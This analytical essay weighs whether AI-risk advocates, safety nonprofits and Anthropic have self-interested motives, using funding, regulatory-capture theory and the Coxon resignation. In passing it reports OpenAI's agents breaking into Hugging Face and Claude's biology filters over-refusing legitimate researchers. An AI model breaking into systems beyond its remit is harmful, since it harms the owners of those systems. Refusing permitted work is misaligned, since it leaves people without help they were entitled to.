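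Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning part of the company would bias what he thought and said about it. Tallinn has said that he also hesitated over signaling approval, and that he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares at the time. He invested, and it still isn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

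Others may suspect less principled reasons, such as protecting his reputation. If AI causes a disaster, or if the public turns against the people who got rich from it, an investor can point to the money he spent trying to stop it. A $1.6 million matching grant is a small expense for someone with a stake worth hundreds of millions. But if about half of his giving does not appear on the fund's public list, that half does little for his public reputation. Donating malaria nets would also improve an investor's image, and it would not annoy his fellow shareholders.

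Another possible motive is influence, since a person who funds both a company and its critics gets a hearing from both, and either may hesitate to offend him. If Tallinn wanted influence over Anthropic, he had little in 2023. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that Anthropic did not sign the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, even though Tallinn had led the company's first big funding round and helped found the institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company did not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Semafor's headline adds that Tallinn thinks he failed. It is harder to judge whether he influences the groups that take his grants, because a group that avoids upsetting a donor rarely says so.

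The simplest explanation is that he believes what the groups say. He helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before Anthropic existed, so he did not take up the cause to cover for that investment. The other two motives may well play a part too. None of the three gives a donor a financial reason to want the danger exaggerated, although conviction alone can lead people to exaggerate.

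### Future donations and the price of Anthropic shares

The groups' future income may depend on AI companies far more than their past income did. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL. The company plans to put another 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $75 billion at the same price. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of shares to charity with shares of its own. Many of the 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027, so most of this money has yet to arrive.

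Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Only one of them has done so far. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) calls the figure a modelled projection that nobody outside has verified. It is unclear how much of the money would go to AI safety, since the likely recipients also include campaigns against poverty and for animal welfare.

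If the founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety over 20 years, the field would receive $560 million a year, more than 13 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes in 2024. If a halt halved the value of the shares, that would fall to $280 million a year. AI safety groups as a whole therefore have a new financial reason not to want a halt, and defenders can fairly say that those who call for one are arguing against their own field's future income.

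A single group, however, would expect to lose very little by campaigning for a halt. If MIRI could expect $5 million a year from this source and its campaign raised the chance of a halt by one percentage point, its expected loss would be 1 percent of the $2.5 million a year that a halt would cost it, or $25,000 a year. Even that assumes MIRI could expect the $5 million, and employees of Anthropic may not be eager to fund an organisation that wants to stop Anthropic.

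That reluctance is the basis of the opposite argument, that dependence on AI wealth will make safety groups softer. This can happen without threats, because donors who made their money at Anthropic will tend to like work that fits its plans, such as tests of its models or research that makes them easier to control. Groups that want binding limits will find it harder to raise money, and some will moderate their demands or close. The usual comparison is with a drug company that funds the institute testing its drugs. Even if the drugs are excellent and the scientists honest, the institute becomes less able to report that a drug doesn't work.

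Stan sees this dependence spreading to the outsiders who inspect AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as one of its investigators. Stan describes such scrutiny as a "derivative" of AI valuations. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication whose *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* is one of the fuller accounts of these gifts.

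Bass thinks that Anthropic's rising value enriches the foundations, which then pay for more warnings about AI, and that the warnings bring regulation that protects Anthropic. He also says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is on Anthropic's "payroll". A grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares is not a wage from Anthropic, though it can make the recipient cautious in some of the same ways. Bass doesn't explain why a network that protects Anthropic would fund demands to shut down Anthropic's research.

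If Bass is right, alarm should grow with Anthropic's value, including the kind of alarm that leads to a halt. If the softening theory is right, talk of danger may grow, but demands that would constrain Anthropic should lose support. The couple's large grants fit the softening theory somewhat better, since they go to research and policy institutes and none go to the halt groups. But Coefficient Giving seems to have had the same preferences before Anthropic was worth much.

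Better evidence should come over the next few years. Observers could check whether groups that recommend binding limits grow more slowly than the rest of the field, and whether groups with Anthropic donors criticise OpenAI more harshly than Anthropic for the same conduct. If most of the funding came from government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or from foundations whose money was not made in AI, it would matter much less whether groups softened their positions to please donors who own shares in AI companies.

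Safety groups have already seen one donor's fortune disappear. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities faced demands to return grants from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. An adviser quoted by Transformer argues that gifts of Anthropic shares would be safer, because the donors earned them legitimately and no court would claw them back even if the AI industry crashed. But a fall in the share price would still shrink any gifts that groups had yet to receive.

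### Organisations that need a danger to last

Even if no donor owned AI shares, a nonprofit that exists to fight a danger would still depend on that danger for its income. Sociologists have studied what such organisations do when their purpose disappears. Sheldon Messinger's 1955 article describes the Townsend movement, which campaigned during the Depression for generous pensions for the elderly. As Social Security grew and the economy recovered, the movement lost nearly all its members, but its leaders kept it alive with social events and vitamin sales. David Sills, in *The Volunteers* (1957), studied the American foundation behind the March of Dimes, which had funded the development of a polio vaccine. The foundation still had a large staff and local chapters all over the country, but it had achieved its goal. In 1958 it took up birth defects. It survived without pretending that polio was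 still a threat, so an organisation's wish to outlast its goal does not always lead it to exaggerate.

The danger that MIRI warns about has no endpoint as easy to recognise as the fall in polio cases after the vaccine came into use. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the field's concerns may only show themselves in the future, so its members get little feedback on whether their strategies work. This also makes it easy for an organisation to go on warning indefinitely, because each year without a catastrophe is consistent with the claim that one is still to come.

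MIRI's critics add that its leaders are paid well for their warnings. American nonprofits have to publish what they pay their leaders, and by recent figures MIRI pays Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000. The critics argue that if the two men announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donors would leave, and that neither has the skills to earn as much elsewhere.

Their defenders have good answers to questions about pay. OpenAI has advertised salaries of $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares, for researchers who work on catastrophic risk. Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI and could probably earn more in industry. Yudkowsky says he once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI salary, partly so that he would have enough savings to feel free to change his mind. A co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that wants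 to automate work, also called the claim that money shaped Yudkowsky's views "very weak", even though he rejects Yudkowsky's forecasts and expects to profit if AI advances quickly.

MIRI itself might not survive such a change of mind, because replacing all its donors would be harder than it is for a person with savings to admit a mistake and find other work. But MIRI has changed course twice, which is some evidence that it could. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He says that by 2001 he had realised that such a machine might not be safe by default, and had told the main backer, who was paying for speed. Campos and Schiff say the organisation itself turned to the risks in 2005. In the early 2020s Yudkowsky decided that research on controlling AI would not succeed in time, and MIRI moved from that research to warning the public.

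A critic could count both changes as the behaviour Sills described, in which an organisation finds a new purpose to survive. The first is hard to explain that way, because hardly anyone was paying for warnings about AI in 2001, and the person funding MIRI wanted the opposite. The second fits the criticism better, since by then the public was interested in AI and it was easier to win support for alarming forecasts.

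MIRI's interest in its own survival is a poor explanation of why it demands a worldwide halt. The safest demand for an organisation is one that donors like and governments never grant. Governments are very unlikely to grant a halt, but a milder demand would be nearly as safe and would attract richer donors. Good Ventures' large grants go to people who study, test and help govern AI, and MIRI had some of that money until it made the halt its main cause. An interest in survival does give good reason to expect that MIRI would be slow to announce that the danger had passed.

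## Whether restraint would hurt the companies

An AI company employee who calls for restraint is arguing against her employer's interests only if restraint would cost the company money. That is hard to establish, because firms sometimes profit from rules that bind them.

### How a rule can help the firms it binds

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get regulation because they want it, and that it mostly benefits them. An established industry often prefers limits on entry to a cash subsidy, since the subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. One of his examples was the American aviation regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

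Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule raises competitors' costs more, they sell less or charge more, and the firm can raise its price. The firm gains if its price rises by more than its cost per unit.

Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue would pay less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic was earning revenue at a slightly higher rate in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A startup with $100 million in revenue would pay half its revenue and might close. If its closure let the large company charge 0.5 percent more, that company would collect an extra $325 million and be $275 million better off after paying for the rule.

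The price rise is the weak point in this example, because a startup with $100 million in revenue probably does little to hold down the price of the best models. Other large companies keep prices down, and they can afford the $50 million too, so the leader's gain could be close to zero.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, gave the best-known account of how sincere and selfish people come to support the same rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he described laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal alcohol on Sundays without competition, but their profits did not make the Baptists any less sincere.

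An AI researcher who fears AI could be in the Baptists' position. If a law would make her company richer, she may still be sincere in supporting it, but her support is not evidence that she is.

The details of a law can help distinguish the two kinds of supporter. Unlike a bootlegger, a Baptist would want the police to arrest bootleggers too. Similarly, a company that wants protection from rivals will favour rules that are burdensome for them but easy for it to follow.

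### Who gains from which rule

The table gives the likely effects of five kinds of restraint, assuming each applies to every large American developer. Open-weight developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run them.

| Restraint | Leading company | Followers close behind | New entrants | Open-weight developers | Investors in the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Pays little | Pay little | Pay a lot unless exempt | Pay little | Hardly affected |
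| Licensing | Gains if newcomers have to queue | Gain or lose, depending on the queue | Lose heavily | Lose heavily | Probably gain |
| Outside testing, with power to block | Loses time, because officials stop its models first | Lose less time | Unaffected if exempt | Lose heavily if blocked | Lose a little |
| Industry-wide pace limit | Saves money but may lose its lead | Gain if only the most capable models have to wait | Gain time | Gain time | Wait longer for growth |
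| Halt | Loses its future products | Lose too, but can catch up first | Can never overtake | Can catch up, then must stop | Lose heavily |

Disclosure rules do little harm to a leading company because it already publishes most of what they require. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the AI policy group Encode, complains that Anthropic wrote a second safety framework that is weaker than its own policy and has no binding rules on how it uses models internally. If a company can meet a disclosure law that way, an employee who asks for one is hardly threatening her employer's revenue, unless the company has something damaging to disclose.

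Licensing, under which a developer needs permission to train or release a model, fits Stigler's theory best. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, imagines models queuing for approval like drivers at an American licensing office. An established company can keep selling its current model while the next one waits, but a startup whose first model is in the queue has nothing to sell.

Outside testing exposes the leading company more than its rivals, because its models usually reach dangerous abilities first. A company that advertises how dangerous its models are also gives officials a reason to stop them. Models were held back even without a new law in the summer of 2026. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune reported, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after finding similar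 capabilities in it.

The effect of a pace limit depends on how legislators write it. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Suppose company A finishes such a model on January 1, and company B matches it on April 1. With a 90-day wait, A can't use its model this way until April 1. If the rule covers only models that set a new record, B can use its model immediately and A loses its lead. If the rule also covers B's model, B has to wait until the end of June and A keeps its three-month lead. A company seeking regulatory capture would want the second version. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait on itself that applies only to models that advance the frontier, which is the version that helps followers.

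A halt would almost certainly hurt the leading companies. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent, or about $7.4 billion of profit a year at that pace. Its market value in late November was about $1.3 trillion, roughly 175 times that profit, so investors were paying mainly for future growth. If a halt let Anthropic cut its research spending so far that it kept half its revenue as profit, it would earn about $34 billion a year. At 20 times profit, a more ordinary price for a company that has stopped growing, it would be worth about $670 billion, roughly half its November value.

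Even that is generous, because competitors would catch up with Anthropic's best permitted model and prices would fall. Anthropic has also signed about $450 billion in cloud computing agreements for the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes. It could use the computers to run existing models, but it would still be paying for capacity meant for growth that the halt had prevented.

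An employee who calls for a halt is therefore asking for something that would hurt the company, while one who calls for disclosure or licensing mostly is not. Jacob Coxon's suggestion of a temporary ban on improving what models can do is close to a halt. It is harder to say whether the tools for slowing down that *Pacing the Frontier* requested would hurt the leading companies, since a pace limit could either reduce their lead or protect it.

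### The charge of capture

Sacks granted in May 2025 that mass unemployment and loss of control over AI were legitimate worries, but said the hype had gone far beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals in November 2026. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that regulating companies with many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and keep new competitors out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off.

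A company that is ahead also has the most to gain from freezing the race. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown, with two profitable quarters in a row and a stock market listing on the way. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar charge about countries, accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

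Anthropic usually replies that it exempts small developers, which is true of the framework it published in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover only companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The startup in the earlier example would pay nothing unless it spent that much on research.

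The exemption removes only part of the problem. If a rule costs $50 million to follow, a company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would pay 10 percent of that revenue, about 130 times the share the leader would pay. Anthropic also wants the thresholds to depend eventually on what a model can do, because dangerous abilities will become cheaper to build. That makes sense if the aim is safety, but it would also bring smaller companies under the rules over time.

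The best evidence for capture is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to people in Congress, which leaked in October 2026. thezvi describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, but weaker overall. The draft would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Calvin thought some of its wording was meant to stop states from blocking dangerous AI systems. He also thought it set an extremely high bar for the federal government to block a model's development or release, though he granted that it had good provisions too.

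A bootlegger would want these details, because one weak federal rule is cheaper to comply with than several strict state rules, and a power that officials can almost never use barely restricts a company. Amodei had argued in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, so the draft appeared to undercut his public position. After Amodei's November essay, Sacks asked on X, "Is Dario unaware of what his own lobbyists have been pushing for?"

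That essay took a different position from the draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked Congress to make federal safety law a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed the rules (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company seeking regulatory capture would normally ask for protection from both stricter state laws and this kind of liability.

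A draft that a company circulates privately is usually better evidence of what it wants than an essay it publishes after the draft has leaked, though the draft may also be an opening offer. In October the Republicans controlled Congress, and a bill may have had no chance of passing without preemption. By the end of November, Congress was preparing for Democratic control in January, so Anthropic could ask for more. Either an honest company or a calculating one might have changed position then. The high bar for blocking models is harder to explain as a bargaining offer, unless the bill's likely sponsors had insisted on it.

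### What the companies gave up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture when it calls for regulation. He argued that companies now had to slow the improvement of AI itself because safety work could not keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

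Six METR researchers have had that access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But thezvi thinks AI companies have not fully kept the promise, partly to protect their trade secrets.

In February 2026 Anthropic had already dropped a more expensive commitment, a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not make its more dangerous models safe enough. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for handling such models. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. Dropping the promise weakens Anthropic's claim to put safety ahead of business, but it also supports the harm premise. A company has little reason to withdraw a promise that it expects to cost nothing, so Anthropic's leaders probably thought that stopping alone could be very expensive.

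Calvin listed the removal among nine things that made him doubt the company. The others included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the leaked bill. In a long reply, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better, described the spending as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and gave his own list of actions that had cost the company money.

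Some of those acts are better evidence than others:

- **Biology filters.** Claude refuses so many questions about biology that legitimate researchers complain, and competitors advertise that their own models refuse fewer. The filters could save Anthropic from blame for an attack, but the lost business is real and continues every day.
- **The delayed release of Mythos.** Anthropic had models of this class in February and gave them only to selected partners until June, while it improved its safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this used up much of a lead of several months. An early release that led to a wave of hacking would also have been expensive, though.
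- **Export controls.** Anthropic supports American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei says this has caused trouble with partners it depends on, but the limits also raise the costs of Chinese competitors, exactly as Salop and Scheffman would predict.
- **The dispute with the Pentagon.** Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

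The Pentagon dispute is the clearest sacrifice, since Anthropic could have avoided it by agreeing. But it concerned how the military uses AI, so it is weak evidence of whether the company exaggerates the risk of extinction. thezvi accepts that the acts on Amodei's list were sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

Both leading companies also interrupted their own training in 2026. Axios reported in July that Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause. Lawsuits and investigations were possible, so even a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to pause. The pause is therefore weak evidence of OpenAI's motives, even though it set the company back somewhat.

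Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January so that it could better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, planned to move more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied in January. Anthropic continued some small-scale research.

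Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter. If all of that growth came from better models, and the six-week delay pushed back every later improvement by the same amount, revenue would be roughly 16 percent lower than otherwise, or $2.7 billion on a quarter like that one. The true cost is probably much smaller, since growth also comes from new customers and more computing power, but it could still far exceed the $50 million in the compliance example. Google has not slowed down, and released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

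Investors didn't appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 5 percent on the day Amodei announced it, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which cites CNBC. But Amodei also wrote in the essay that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, which was good commercial news, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. One day's trading, a week and a half after a turbulent listing, can't separate the effects of the delay and the software news, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders fear a short delay.

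In the November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not develop it first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

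So Amodei supports most of the restraints that a leading company could live with and rejects the one that would ruin its business plan. Either self-interest or his stated reasons could explain this. To help distinguish the two explanations, thezvi, crediting the blogger Scott Alexander, suggests asking whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Fear of authoritarian states would then no longer be a reason to refuse, and if he said yes, he would be endorsing a pause that would badly hurt Anthropic.

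### Whether danger sells

Richard Seymour called AI doomsaying a sales pitch in Jacobin in September 2026. If he is right, a company can profit from a warning even if it opposes every rule that might follow. In an ordinary moral panic, people in authority stir up fear of a group with little power. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that in the panic about AI, company leaders instead stir up fear of their own products, which makes the products look more valuable.

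Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence that talk of extinction increases investment and found none. Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both this growth and the concern about extinction. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the conclusion suits his employer, but readers can easily check the argument without trusting him. It shows only that the link between talk of extinction and investment is unproven.

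Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential buyers of its shares, is a good place to test the theory. Published on October 26, 2026, it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking a listing. The risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

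The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock market listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). American law lets investors sue a company that hid a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to list too many.

Anthropic's own statements to investors are more useful evidence. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic also said that a serious accident at any AI company could lead to sweeping regulation that would harm Anthropic's business. These passages count slightly against both the sales theory and the capture theory, but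 a lawyer would list regulation as a risk even if the company's lobbyists hoped to profit from it.

thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Extinction gets only a brief mention. If Anthropic's leaders believed that fear raised the share price, they had a strong reason to emphasise it to investors, although they could also be sued for exaggerating. He also found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI. Amodei is asking Congress to slow down precisely that process. A law that bound every American company would spare Anthropic from falling behind at home, but it would not bind Chinese developers.

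The company's valuation offers another test. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. Its revenue in the second half of that year was about $3.4 billion, or $6.8 billion annualized, so it was worth about 27 times its annualized revenue. In late November 2026, after months of warnings from its own staff and its chief executive, it was worth about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. This ratio usually falls as companies grow, and it might have fallen further without the warnings. But fear isn't needed to explain Anthropic's enormous rise in value, because its revenue rose even faster.

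If fear also helped to bring in that revenue, other AI companies should be trying to frighten people too, but many prefer to reassure them. In July 2026, days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, almost every major technology company signed a letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Companies that thought the public would pay more for a dangerous technology would be unlikely to campaign to let anyone download it.

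The sales theory is more plausible for recruits than for customers. Amodei wrote in the November essay that many people had joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which often then become interested in it. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, so a reputation for taking the danger seriously is worth a lot of money to an AI company. An employee who says publicly that AI could kill everyone may therefore help Anthropic recruit, even if the law she wants would cost it billions.

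## Status, career and belief in a cause as motives

Kokotajlo and Coxon did things that someone who wanted money would rarely do. But money is only one kind of gain, and the motive premise is that nobody seeking gain would do them. A researcher who forfeits her shares may win admiration, find a more interesting job, or advance a cause she cares about more than her savings. In the earlier example with invented percentages, a public resignation favoured sincerity over greed by ten to one, but sincerity over a wish for status by only two to one.

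### Two theories of status

In a 1983 essay, *The Field of Cultural Production, or: The Economic World Reversed*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a part of French literary life in which poets wrote for other poets, and a writer who sold well lost their respect. Writers who turned down money therefore gained recognition, which Bourdieu called symbolic capital, and they could later turn it into posts, prizes and sometimes money. He thought the poets sincerely felt they were acting for art's sake and weren't calculating, because people who spend years in such a circle come to want what it honours.

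Applied to AI, Bourdieu's theory predicts that researchers will give up shares if they belong to a circle that can see the sacrifice and honours it. The theory also explains why Coxon left in September instead of waiting until November, which a wish for money can't. Waiting would have made him richer but less interesting to the press, so someone seeking admiration had a reason to leave early. Mills and NDTV both made much of the shares he had given up.

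In *The Economy of Esteem* (2004), the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Philip Pettit treat esteem as something like a market. People can't buy esteem directly, because nobody can decide to think well of someone in return for payment. But they can trade attention and praise, and they can choose to act in front of the right audience. An act earns more esteem when more people see it, when those people are good judges, and when few others do the same. People who obviously seek esteem get less of it, so they have to hide that they want it.

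If advocates are seeking status, they will speak out where they expect approval and keep quiet where they expect contempt. The first few researchers to resign should earn far more esteem than the fiftieth, who will earn little, although by then staying may have become embarrassing.

Brennan and Pettit's theory is easier to test than Bourdieu's. A critic who follows Bourdieu can count both public admiration and public ridicule as rewards, by arguing that ridicule brings honour in some smaller circle. Brennan and Pettit's theory fails if the person could not have expected the esteem she later received.

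### The audience for Coxon's warning

Coxon stood to gain a lot of esteem. Hindustan Times describes him as one of hundreds of similar researchers in Silicon Valley's AI companies, and he was hardly known even among AI safety advocates. Within days of his post, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his forecasts. The Stanford Review, a student publication, counts 27 members of Congress who reposted the thread and lists five national news organisations that featured him in two days.

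Coxon says the response to his thread surprised him. That is easy to believe, since it got more than 170 million views, but he must have expected some audience. According to The Stanford Review, The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted the thread. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, so he needed other people to spread it. The accounts of Kokotajlo and Nathan Calvin of Encode were among three that reposted the thread within 15 minutes.

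On September 24 the technology and politics outlet Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been booking Coxon's interviews. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), Pirate Wires had a September 9 email in which the firm tried to arrange an interview with him. Two people with direct knowledge also said the firm was working with him. That same day Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing and "coming out". "Not at all," Coxon replied. He gave The Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He said he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

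The firm sent the email a day after the post, so it doesn't contradict the narrower denial. RedState argues that it does contradict "Not at all". If the firm was already acting for Coxon, RedState is right on an ordinary reading of Baier's question, but Coxon may have thought Baier was asking who had put him up to it.

The evidence that the firm was involved before the post is thinner. One source told Pirate Wires that DEY. had booked MIRI's Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. The claim appears in Pirate Wires' own summary of its story, which SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If the source is right, the firm knew the resignation was coming, but it may not have heard this from Coxon. DEY. works with MIRI, and by his own account Coxon had asked members of the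 AI safety community for advice after deciding to leave. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions, and the reports don't identify who paid the firm, if anyone did.

Having a publicist is weak evidence of wanting status, because someone who wants Congress to act needs publicity as much as someone who wants fame. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* points out that the Pirate Wires story does not establish that Coxon made up his warnings. The publicity firm also does not work only for people who share his fears, since its clients have included Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has criticised talk of AI extinction for years.

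The episode does more damage to Coxon's reliability as a witness, because "not at all" was at best a careless answer to a question about himself. Much of what the public knows about his resignation, including the shares he gave up and his reasons for leaving, comes from him.

### What others gained, and what it cost them

Other researchers who left AI companies also gained a public role. Kokotajlo's forecasting group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might escape control, and US Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read it. William Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee a few months after leaving OpenAI. Coxon told TIME that Kokotajlo's group inspires him and that he hopes to do similar work.

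Calling for restraint can bring status and career rewards, but it is an odd plan for someone who simply wants to get ahead. Leading AI companies pay researchers far more than nonprofits do, and a researcher who has publicly attacked one company may alarm others. Career ambition therefore best explains the advocacy of people who care more about influencing AI policy than about money, and they are hard to tell apart from people who believe in the cause.

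Publicity also brought contempt. AI boosters called Coxon's resignation part of a coordinated plot, and social media users mocked him in November for keeping his OpenAI shares. An AFP report in The Standard said that the attention had taken a toll on him and that he sometimes stared into space, though he said he felt fine. Resigning also ends a researcher's daily contact with the colleagues best able to judge her work, whose esteem Brennan and Pettit would count more heavily than a stranger's. A status-seeker could have foreseen much of this, since critics had been mocking Yudkowsky for years.

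Coxon's second thoughts about resigning also fit the status account badly. The alternative he had in mind was safety research at Anthropic, where hardly anyone would have heard of him. This is only weak evidence, because people usually know to give a noble reason for a regret.

Researchers who warned about AI could not count on fame either. Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon at school, left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August 2026. He later wrote on X that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". His warning was much like Coxon's but did not start a worldwide argument.

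Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term safety of AGI had left in the preceding months. Most of those who left made no public accusation. Defenders of the advocates can cite these departures as evidence that people leave over safety without wanting attention, although some probably left only because they had better offers.

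But quiet departures also make it more likely that those who do speak want recognition. Suppose 100 researchers leave over safety, of whom 80 mainly fear AI and 20 mainly want to be admired. If a tenth of the first group and four fifths of the second speak out, the public hears from 8 people who mainly fear AI and 16 who mainly want admiration. These fractions are invented, and exit agreements like OpenAI's could keep sincere people quiet for reasons unrelated to modesty. Still, an observer who sees only the speakers will overestimate how common the wish for attention is among those who leave.

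### A reward that came 51 years later

In early 1944 the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos to join the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. He believed the bomb was justified only to deter Hitler from using one. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its own project, he asked to leave. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

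Joseph Rotblat won no admiration by leaving the Manhattan Project. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) he recalled that security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and that he agreed to tell colleagues the reason was worry about his wife in Poland. He moved into medical physics. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

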